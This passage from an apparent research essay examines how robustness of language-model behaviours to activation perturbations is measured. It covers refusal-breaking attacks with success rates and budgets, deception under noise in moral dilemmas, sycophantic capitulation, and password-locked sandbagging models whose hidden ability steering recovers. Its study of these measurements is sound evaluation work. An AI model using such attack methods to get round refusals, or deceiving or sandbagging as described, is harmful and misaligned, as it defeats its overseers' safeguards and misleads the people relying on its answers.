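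The same coefficient gave pushes of different relative sizes across the five models. If d is the direction and h the activation, a coefficient of 1 gives a push of relative size ‖d‖/‖h‖, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.27. This ratio did not rise steadily with model size, so it can't by itself explain a steady rise in the effect.

The readout, the quantity used to measure the effect, probably contributed. Suppose a push adds 2 to a word's log-odds in two models. The word's probability might rise from 1% to about 7% in one model and from 20% to about 65% in the other. A readout based on probability can therefore make one model look much more steerable when both respond equally in log-odds. Wu and colleagues' improved readout compares the log-probabilities of words for the target concept and a control concept, such as Paris and Tokyo.

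With this readout, they tested all four combinations of unit (raw or relative) and operating point (fixed or selected), and none showed a significant trend with model size. They conclude that correcting any one of the unit, the readout or the operating point is enough to remove the trend. Because all four combinations used the improved readout, the comparison shows most directly that correcting the readout is enough. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.62. This interval only just includes zero, so the evidence that the trend was removed is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

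Fixing the layer and strength in advance can give the opposite impression. With a perturbation applied at two thirds of each model's depth and as long as the activation, results seemed to decline with model size. The next table compares these results with those Wu and colleagues got by choosing the layer and strength on some concepts and testing them on others. A concept passes if its direction favours the target words, the control concept's direction favours the control words, and random directions favour neither.

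| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed point | Pass rate, selected point | Mean effect, selected point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The fixed-point results appear to come from eight concepts, so a single concept changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The selected-point results cover 24 concepts. The effect is the change in log-probability of the target words relative to the control words.

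At the selected points, the slope was +0.31 per doubling of parameter count, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues describe this as no detectable trend and acknowledge that a moderate one remains possible. At the upper end of the interval, the effect would increase by about 3.3 over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, compared with an average effect of 12.

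The uncertainty about model size in general is probably larger, because the interval comes from resampling concepts and doesn't account for chance differences between separately trained models. A straight line through the five mean effects has nearly the same slope, but a standard interval that treats each model as one data point runs from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five models are too few to tell whether steerability changes with size.

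For all five models, the search selected a layer at about 80% of the model's depth. The search tested only 40%, 60% and 80%, so this agreement is limited evidence, and the best layer may be deeper still. The readout also favours late layers, because a perturbation there affects the next word more directly.

The selected strengths may not be useful for writing text, either. The search tried pushes from 25% to 400% of the activation norm. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a push of 20% towards Paris put the Eiffel Tower into an otherwise fluent story, while a push of 35% made the model repeat "Parisian" over and over. The audit therefore compares how far word probabilities can move, not how well each model can be steered while it still writes normally.

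### Differences that remain between families

The model families differed even with relative units and selected operating points. Among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the mean effect was 21.0 for Gemma-2-9B, 13.2 for Qwen3-8B, 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.0 for Ministral-8B. This does not necessarily mean that Gemma's concepts are three times as easy to move as Ministral's.

Several other explanations fit the same numbers. Each model had its own selected strength, so the effects are closer to the largest response each model can give than to its response to an equal perturbation. The same sentences may also yield a cleaner direction in one model than in another. The readout depends on how each model splits words into tokens and how sharply it separates likely words from unlikely ones. The Qwen3 models were also base models, while the other three had gone through instruction tuning.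 Wu and colleagues caution that normalising "does not guarantee equal functional dose across models".

The ranking of models also depends on which summary statistic is used. Ministral-8B had the smallest effect of the four, but its pass rate was 96%, the same as Gemma's, so its directions worked reliably even though they moved the probabilities less. Among the five largest models, which Wu and colleagues tested with fewer layers and strengths, Gemma-2-27B had by far the largest effect, at 22.9, but passed on only 54% of concepts. Mistral-Small-24B had an effect of 5.5 and passed on 92%.

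Instruction tuning alone can produce larger differences than those between the four families. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models towards moral concerns such as care and fairness. They set the size of each push as a fraction of the activation norm and measured the slope of the change in answers to a moral questionnaire as that fraction grew. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 for the base model and 1.42 for the instruction-tuned one. In Mistral-7B, it was 0.13 and 2.62, a twentyfold difference. In the Qwen models, tuning instead reduced the slope by a factor of roughly two to four.

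A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain these gaps. But the slopes don't reflect sensitivity alone, because Yu and colleagues built new directions and chose the best layer for each version. When they tested how steering affects general knowledge, for example, they steered Mistral's base version at layer 31 and its tuned version at layer 11.

That check also shows that the same relative budget can have unequal side effects in different models. Pushing away from the moral concern by 40% of the norm lowered the MMLU score of base Qwen2.5-7B by 5.2 points but didn't lower the tuned version's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 2.9 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version lost 0.2. At budgets up to 20% of the norm, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.3 points, so a 20% budget would keep the damage small in all of them, though not equal.

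### Opposite rankings of the same three models

Attacks on refusal raise the same problem, with more at stake, because readers may use the result to decide which model is safer. Jiang and colleagues propose a measure called the latent vulnerability score, which divides the loss of safety by the size of the perturbation that caused it. For one prompt, the score is

$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\big)}{\log\big(1 + \|\delta\|_2\big) + 0.0001}$$

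Here y is the model's ordinary answer, y′ is its answer under the perturbation δ, and S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, which is higher for safer answers. The length ‖δ‖₂ covers all the prompt's tokens together, and the small constant prevents division by zero. A model's score is the median over 24 harmful prompts.

They also ran a more familiar test at the same middle layer. They searched over perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 6% of the activation norm, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the results of both tests on the unmodified models, and how many steps of retraining on harmful examples it took before a model complied with 80% of harmful requests.

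| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Looks most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no perturbation | 0% | 2% | 13% | Qwen |
| Harmful answers, searched perturbation | 3% | 9% | 48% | Qwen |
| Harmful answers, random perturbation of same length | 1% | 5% | 12% | Qwen |
| Latent vulnerability score | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 | Llama, narrowly |
| Retraining steps, first dataset | 10 | 17 | 25 | Gemma |
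| Retraining steps, second dataset | 20 | 12 | 18 | Llama |

Qwen is clearly the most vulnerable model by attack success. Its rate is 48%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 58%, which is well above the intervals for Gemma and Llama. Those two overlap each other. Qwen is the least vulnerable by the latent vulnerability score, and the retraining tests rank the three models in two other orders.

The two perturbation tests differ in almost every choice that defines a budget. For the latent vulnerability score, the search had an L∞ limit of 0.1% of the largest coordinate in the prompt's activations and took 10 steps. The other search had an L2 limit and took 16 steps. As the earlier conversion between norms showed, no fixed factor turns one limit into the other, so the two searches may have pushed one model harder than another.

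The denominator can lower a score without any gain in safety, because the L∞ limit is relative but the formula divides by a function of the raw length. Suppose a second model has activations 100 times as large as the first's, so a perturbation of length 1,000 causes the same loss of safety in it as one of length 10 causes in the first. The denominators are about 6.9 for the second model and 2.4 for the first, so the second model's score is about a third of the first's. That would be enough to produce the gap between 0.23 and 0.08, but Jiang and colleagues don't give the raw lengths needed to check whether it did.

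The numerator favours models whose ordinary answers are already unsafe. Lowering one model's harmlessness from 1.0 to 0.2 counts as a loss of 0.8, while lowering another's from 0.4 to 0 counts as a loss of only 0.4, even though the second model ends up less safe. Qwen gave harmful answers to 13% of direct requests before any perturbation, so it had less safety to lose on those prompts. The effect would be larger if its other answers also scored lower on harmlessness.

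The median could also account for part of the reversal, because it measures the loss of safety on a typical prompt rather than how often a model fails badly, which is what attack success rate measures. If a perturbation turns 48% of a model's refusals into harmful answers and leaves the other 52% unchanged, the median loss of safety is zero. A second model whose answers all become slightly less harmless, but never harmful, would get a higher vulnerability score.

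Running both scoring methods on both sets of answers would show how much of the reversal comes from scoring and how much from the attacks. Jiang and colleagues compare scores only between versions of one model, and do not rank the three models by score, because its absolute value depends on activation scale. The score performed well in comparisons between versions, with deliberately weakened versions of the three models scoring 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

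The disagreement extends beyond this score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) measured how perturbations affect language models' outputs, hidden states and attention heads. The ordering of the perturbation profiles depended on the measure and was only partly consistent across models. Differences in how well the perturbed models predicted text, adjusted for unperturbed performance, "do not support a uniform cross-family robustness ranking".

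### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues also tested five publicly released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had safety training, and one of these, Llama-3-8B-RR, was further trained to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content. The fifth, Dolphin, is a Llama model tuned to refuse less. The table gives the share of 60 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer. The steering pushes were along a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts, and their size was 6% of the activation norm.

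| Model | No perturbation | Searched | Random control for search | Steered | Random control for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Qwen gave harmful answers to 15% of requests both without perturbation and under random perturbations. The search added 8 points, which was not statistically significant, so the searched results alone don't establish that Qwen is more than ten times as easy to attack as Gemma. Steering did have a significant effect, with 16 harmful answers against 8 for its control. Qwen's refusals are less reliable than Gemma's to begin with, and there is modest evidence that one direction weakens them further.

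Dolphin has the highest attack success rate, but we can learn very little about perturbations from it because the model already complies with most requests and random perturbations work about as well as chosen ones.

At the other end, the test can't separate Gemma from Llama-3-8B-RR. Zero failures in 60 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and both models might fail at a somewhat larger budget. A stronger search could also change the result. The earlier re-examination of models hardened the same way as Llama-3-8B-RR raised attack success to 100%, mainly by improving the search.

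### What a fair ranking would need

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair. The paper is about attacks through prompts, but the same reasoning applies to perturbations. Testing two models at 6% of the norm is a fair comparison only if 6% is equally challenging for both, and no experiment has established that it is.

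No single budget is known to be equivalent across models, so the experimenter should measure attack success at budgets ranging from those that have no effect to those at which the text breaks down. The resulting curves show whether the models' ranking depends on the budget. They also avoid the ties at zero that make it impossible to rank Gemma and Llama-3-8B-RR.

The curves also show how large an error in the unit the ranking can tolerate. Suppose attack success reaches 50% at a length r_A in model A and r_B in model B, and write u_A and u_B for the length that counts as one unit in each. Model A is more robust when

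$$\frac{r_A}{u_A} > \frac{r_B}{u_B}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{r_A}{r_B} > \frac{u_A}{u_B}$$

The activation norm is 403.3 for Gemma-2-9B and 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. If refusal broke at a perturbation length of 100 in Gemma and 5 in Llama, Gemma would look 20 times as robust in raw units. Relative to the norms, Llama would look about twice as robust, because its refusal would break at 53% of its norm and Gemma's at 25%. Gemma would lead in both units only if it could withstand a perturbation more than about 43 times as long as Llama can.

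A ranking of models should hold in any unit that has some justification, such as fractions of the mean or median norm, standard deviations of natural activations, or the amount of off-target damage. It doesn't need to hold in raw units, because rescaling a model's activations changes its raw breaking point without changing its behaviour. A single extreme token can double the mean norm, so switching from the mean to the median could reverse the order of two models if one withstands 1.3 times the relative push of the other, but a reversal is much less likely if it withstands ten times as much.

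Each model also needs its own matched random controls and a success rate at zero budget, which is the share of answers that are harmful without any perturbation. If these starting rates differ, the experimenter can count only the prompts that both models refuse when unperturbed. This measures only how robust their shared refusals are, and the experimenter should report the unperturbed failures separately.

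Researchers should choose layers for each model on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Wu and colleagues did with concepts, and should keep searching until more effort no longer changes the result. They also need more than one score. A classifier can count harmful answers, a graded score can show how harmful they are, and a coherence check can identify answers that are merely broken. Averaging these scores into one number would hide any disagreement between them.

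Bhandari and Wade compare a model with compressed copies of itself without giving them all the same budget. For each version, they find the coefficient that produces a set share, such as half, of its largest behavioural effect, and then compare the loss in mathematical ability. For unrelated models, half of the largest effect could be a big change in one and a small change in the other, so a fixed target would be better, such as 50% compliance with requests the model originally refused. The experimenter could then compare how much general ability each model has lost when it reaches that target.

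By these standards, the results for the three small models support only a limited ranking. At one middle layer and 6% of the activation norm, Qwen 2.5 3B gave way far more often than Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 3B, and the random controls explain only part of the difference. The data don't show whether Qwen would still rank last at other layers, at other budgets or with the budget measured in standard deviations, and they don't establish an order between Gemma and Llama.

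## Can a budget be compared across dispositions?

Comparing two dispositions of one model, such as refusing harmful requests and answering honestly, avoids some of the problems of comparing different models. Both tests use the same activations, so a perturbation of 10% of the activation norm has the same length in each. If refusal fails at 5% and honesty holds until 10%, the model's honesty would seem more robust.

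But the honest answers may have started further from the point where they flip. The scoring may also count failures to refuse more readily than dishonest answers, or the search may have found a more effective perturbation against refusal than against honesty.

### Distance to the tipping point

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p. The log-odds of refusing, log(p/(1 − p)), are zero when p is 50%, which is the tipping point. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, log-odds changed in proportion to the strength of a push, up to a limit. If a behaviour starts at log-odds L and each unit of push lowers them by a, it flips at a push of size

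$$r^* = \frac{L}{a}$$

This flip size combines the starting distance L with the sensitivity a. Here is an invented example.

| Disposition | Starting probability | Starting log-odds | Drop in log-odds per 1% of norm | Flip size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99% | 4.6 | 0.5 | 9.2% of norm |
| Honesty | 80% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 6.9% of norm |

Refusal takes a larger push to flip here because it starts much further from the tipping point, even though each unit of push weakens it two and a half times as much as it weakens the other behaviour. Comparing flip sizes shows how hard an attacker has to push, while comparing sensitivities shows which behaviour responds more to a given push, and the two comparisons rank the behaviours in opposite order.

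Flip size also affects how much off-target damage the push does. For small pushes, off-target KL grows roughly with the square of the push size, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found the same pattern for losses in text prediction. If the two pushes in the example would do equal damage at equal size, flipping refusal does (9.2/6.9)², or about 1.8, times as much damage as flipping honesty.

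Some dispositions don't change in proportion to the size of the perturbation. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied models trained to hide an ability by answering multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They found a direction that separates activations in the locked state (without the password) from those in the unlocked state (with it), then moved activations by setting their coordinate along that direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was −28 in the locked state and 68 in the unlocked one. As the coordinate moved from the locked value toward the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around 61% of the way.

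An experimenter with a budget of 40% of that distance would find almost none of the hidden ability, while one with a budget of 80% would find nearly all of it. Setting the coordinate to zero, a common way to remove a direction, covered only 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy.

The activation norm doesn't determine the distance between a disposition's two states. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers can tell two kinds of activations apart after noise is added. The classifiers' robustness depended more on the distance between the two kinds, relative to the noise, than on the activation norm. Two dispositions at the same layer share an activation norm, but the distance between states may be much larger for one than for the other. A push of 10% of the norm could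 therefore cover most of the distance for one disposition and little of it for the other.

### Noise and deception in moral dilemmas

In their honesty experiments, Yuan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared honest answers with deceptive ones rather than with refusals, but the results show how much the starting point matters.

DoubleBind is a set of dilemmas about honesty. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user can either correct the manager or accept the praise. Telling the truth costs the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. A second set adds similar costs to dilemmas from an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas. The model recommends option A or B, either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first.

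Yuan and colleagues ran the noise experiments on Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Olmo 3 7B. They added fresh noise, at 2% of the activation norm, at every step while the model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Deceptive answers flipped more often than honest ones on both sets of dilemmas.

When they instead added the noise once, just before an immediate answer, it had no significant effect except on Gemma 3 12B on DailyDilemmas. They suggest that noise accumulates during reasoning and helps the model leave an unstable deceptive state. The total dose also differs, since the reasoning test applies the noise up to 512 times.

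The noise may also change a word early on, after which the rest of the reasoning takes a different course. Yuan and colleagues found that deceptive answers also flipped more often when the reasoning was resampled without added noise.

Part of this asymmetry may arise because honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers every dilemma twice under identical conditions and recommends honesty 80% of the time. On average, as many answers change from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. But there are four times as many honest answers, so a deceptive answer is four times as likely to flip as an honest one.

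If noise mostly acts like a second run, deceptive answers will flip more often even when the noise doesn't make the model more honest overall. One test is whether the total share of honest answers rises under noise. The model's confidence in its final answer can't rule out the second-run explanation. Gemma 3 27B was over 90% confident in its recommendations, but only after writing a particular piece of reasoning, and different reasoning might have led it to the opposite answer with equal confidence.

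### Paths between two deceptive answers

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether deceptive states occupy a smaller region of activation space. They took pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same kind of recommendation and the same answer letter, such as two deceptive answers that both chose A. They recorded the last-layer activation just before the model named its choice, then moved in small steps along an arc from one activation to the other. They counted a path as surviving if the probability of the letter stayed above 50% throughout.

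They then repeated this with random noise, scaled to the average norm of the two endpoints. Noise at level 1.0 therefore has about the same norm as the activation, which is 50 times the 2% used in the reasoning experiment. These are the results for Olmo 3 7B, with 294 paths of each kind.

| Noise level | Honest paths that survive | Deceptive paths that survive | Deceptive paths, relative to no noise |
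|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.7% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 95.9% | 43.9% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 87.4% | 38.4% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 72.1% | 25.2% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 50.3% | 21.4% | 43% |

At noise level 1.0, 87.4% of honest paths survive but only 38.4% of deceptive ones. Most of this 49-percentage-point gap exists without noise, because half of the deceptive paths fail even at level 0. Going from level 0 to level 1.0 reduces the number of surviving deceptive paths by 23%.

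Even the remaining difference, between 87% and 77%, may partly reflect different starting probabilities. Without noise, the average probability of the chosen letter was 0.98 on honest paths and 0.66 on deceptive ones. A smaller drop may therefore have been enough to take the surviving deceptive paths below 50%.

The other models show how much the result varies.

| Model | Honest, no noise | Deceptive, no noise | Honest, level 1.0 | Deceptive, level 1.0 |
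|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

In Gemma 3 12B, the noise did not reduce the number of surviving deceptive paths. Gemma 3 4B is a cleaner test because every path survived without noise. The gap between its honest and deceptive survival rates is one point at noise level 1.0 and 9.5 points at level 2.0, where 82.2% of honest paths and 72.7% of deceptive ones survive. This is some evidence that deceptive states tolerate less noise, but the effect is much smaller than in the raw figures for Olmo.

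Yuan and colleagues suggest that paths fail without noise because deceptive regions have holes or consist of separate islands. This is hard to reconcile with how transformers work if the experiment used the output of the last layer. After that layer, these models only normalise the activation and multiply it by a matrix to score each token, so the activations that give one token a majority form a convex region. A straight line between two of them stays inside the region. The arc does too, because the token's lead over its rivals is larger there than on the line. A path that fails without noise must therefore have an endpoint where the letter had no majority, and the failure is due to that endpoint rather than to a hole. If the activations came from before the last layer's computation, holes remain possible.

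A failed path also doesn't mean the model became honest, because the test tracks the probability of one letter, and the lost probability could go to any other token.

### What counts as a flip

The scoring method can substantially change a flip rate even when the answers stay the same. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged their answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" A simple scoring method checks whether the reply contains the correct answer. It misses capitulations such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which mention the correct answer while giving it up. Using a language model to judge the final answer instead raised the measured capitulation rate by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 points in Llama.

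They also separated cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from cases where it withdrew its answer without giving another. Qwen switched on 41.8% of initially correct answers and Llama on 43.1%, but Llama withdrew a further 8.2%, against 1.4% for Qwen. Llama therefore looks clearly less robust only if withdrawing counts as a failure.

An error of this size could reverse a comparison between dispositions. In the invented example, honesty flips at 6.9% of the norm. Suppose the scorer misses some lies and reports that 30% of answers have flipped when 50% have. The reported log-odds are 0.85 below their value at 50%. Since log-odds rise by 0.2 for each 1% of the norm, the push has to grow by about 4.2% of the norm before the scorer reports 50%. Honesty's measured flip size becomes about 11%, above refusal's 9.2%.

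A perturbation that makes a model write nonsense can also make refusal look robust and honesty look fragile. The nonsense contains no harmful content, so a test for harmful content may count the refusal as intact. It contains no correct answers either, so a test for correct answers may count honesty as lost.

Perturbed models can also fall back on a default answer. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) includes control questions with no correct answer, such as whether a coin landed on heads. How often the models answered yes depended on each model's bias. If one disposition's test counts "yes" as a failure and another's counts "no", the same bias makes one disposition look weaker and the other stronger. Reversing the answer options on half the questions reduces this problem.

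Honesty also covers more than most benchmarks test. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception. All of them tested for false statements, but only nine tested whether models leave out important information, and three touched on true but misleading statements. A model that stops lying under pressure but starts omitting facts would pass most of these benchmarks.

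The uncertainty remains even when a language model judges the answers. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In some conditions, the choice of judge changed the measured rate by up to 45 points.

### How good the attack is

A disposition can look robust because the attack on it is poor. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the activations that predicts whether a model will give in to a challenge. In an early test on Qwen, using the same examples that built the direction, it ranked a capitulating example above a steadfast one 81% of the time. On new questions, the best figures were 58% in Qwen and 55% in Llama, where guessing gives 50%. The same method perfectly detected whether a prompt contained a challenge, so the method can find a direction when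 one is easy to find.

The result fell below the 70% minimum they had set in advance, so they did not test the direction by changing activations. If they had done so and seen little effect, the models might have looked robust against sycophancy, even though a single sentence from the user made the models abandon more than 40% of their correct answers.

Work on hidden abilities shows how much a better attack can change the result. An earlier benchmark paper had concluded that steering could not unlock these abilities. But Le and colleagues recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven models by setting the coordinate along their direction to its unlocked value at selected layers. On two of the benchmark's models, based on Mistral-7B, they recovered 99% and 94%. Random directions recovered almost nothing, and adding noise to the weights also failed.

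Noise tests can give different results for the same disposition, depending on how the model acquired it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) added noise to the weights of models that deliberately underperformed, then divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where trained models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, a difference too small to detect underperformance reliably. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that were only instructed to underperform.

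*fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* tests the effect of random noise on several behaviours in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Noise at layer 7 made the model more likely to explain its answers faithfully, to tell a four-year-old the truth about Santa, and to solve sums correctly when told to answer like a toddler. The post doesn't rank these behaviours by robustness, and its scoring would make that difficult. For example, an answer about Santa counted as truthful only if it contained the word "fiction", so "your parents buy the presents" would not count.

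Other researchers tune the perturbation separately for the behaviour they study. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for roles such as a skeptic. Before steering, Gemma agreed with users 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. Random vectors of the same strength lowered the log-odds of agreeing by an average of 0.15 in Gemma and 0.76 in Qwen. Part of the role vectors' effect in Qwen may therefore come from disruption that has little to do with sycophancy.

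The next table shows how five studies set the size of their perturbations.

| Study | Behaviour | Size of the perturbation | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Honesty in dilemmas | Noise at 2% of the activation norm | One fixed value |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Sycophancy | Coefficient of 2,000 in Gemma, 200 in Qwen | Range adjusted to activation norms, then largest effect on separate questions |
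| Sharma and colleagues | Sycophancy from stored memories | Coefficients from −6 to 30 | Same range for four models, excluding strengths that broke the text |
| Le and colleagues | Hidden ability | Distance to the unlocked state | Measured in each model |
| *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* | Several, including truthfulness | A range of noise lengths | Comparison across the range |

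These choices suit the individual experiments, but most of them don't show how large an equivalent push against a second disposition would be. The distance used by Le and colleagues comes closest, because an experimenter could measure the distance between refusing and complying in the same way. But a push that covers the whole distance may flip almost any disposition, so it would be more useful to compare what fraction of the distance each one can withstand.

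### A fair test of honesty against refusal

A direct comparison needs one model and two sets of prompts. One set contains harmful requests that the model refuses. The other contains questions that the model clearly knows the answers to and answers truthfully despite a reason to lie. The experiment would have six steps.

1. **Measure the baselines.** Run every prompt ten times without a perturbation and keep 400 of each kind on which the model refuses or tells the truth every time. Ask each question as a choice between two written answers too, which gives the starting log-odds directly.
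2. **Score both dispositions in the same way.** Put each answer into one of four groups: the behaviour holds, it flips, the model does neither, or the text is broken. Count a flip only if the answer is coherent and either harmful or false. Use two judges and check a sample by hand.
3. **Search equally hard.** At every fourth layer, use half the prompts to fit one perturbation against refusal and another against honesty. Add each to all prompt tokens, with the same range of relative budgets and the same number of steps and restarts. Test them on the other 200 prompts.
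4. **Check the attacks.** Try both on prompts where the model only just refuses or only just tells the truth. An attack that fails there is too weak to say anything about the main set. Add random perturbations of the same length, and continue the search until extra effort stops helping.
5. **Measure off-target damage.** Apply the same perturbations to neutral prompts and measure the KL divergence and the loss in general knowledge. Compare the flip rates at equal damage as well as at equal length.
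6. **Find the flip size.** For each disposition and layer, report the smallest budget at which half of the test answers flip, and the damage at that budget.

The third step uses one perturbation for all prompts so that the fifth step can measure its effect on neutral text. A separate search on each prompt could then check the worst case.

Using perturbations of equal length is not enough in the fifth step, because steering two dispositions can have unequal side effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method steered Llama and Qwen models towards compassion without reducing their general ability. Steering towards honesty reduced general ability in Llama but not in Qwen. Llama's activations for ordinary text lay close to the method's boundary between honest and dishonest activations, or on the dishonest side.

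A perturbation can also have side effects that a general-knowledge test would miss. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also made the model agree less with true statements. The neutral prompts should therefore include plain factual claims. Raj tested seven behaviours under shared limits on capability loss, but looked for the largest change within each limit rather than the push needed to flip half the answers.

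With 200 test prompts for each disposition, a flip rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the rate rises by 5 points each time the perturbation grows by 1% of the norm, each flip size is uncertain by about 1.4% of the norm, and the difference between two dispositions' flip sizes by about 2%. An experiment of this size could distinguish a flip size of 7% from one of 10%, but not from one of 8%.

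The conclusion depends on which pattern the experiment finds.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Honesty needs a larger push at every tested layer, and flipping it does more damage | Honesty is harder to overturn than refusal on these prompts with this kind of attack |
| Honesty needs a larger push, but flipping it does no more damage | Honesty withstands longer perturbations, but overturning it costs the attacker no more general ability |
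| The order changes from layer to layer | Each disposition has its own weak layers, and neither is more robust overall |
| The gap disappears among prompts with equal starting log-odds | The honest answers started further from the tipping point |
| One attack fails even on prompts where the model only just holds | Nothing about which disposition is more robust |

Even the first result would apply only to the tested model and the kind of honesty the prompts tested. If they tested only whether the model makes false statements, a much smaller perturbation might make it leave out important facts.
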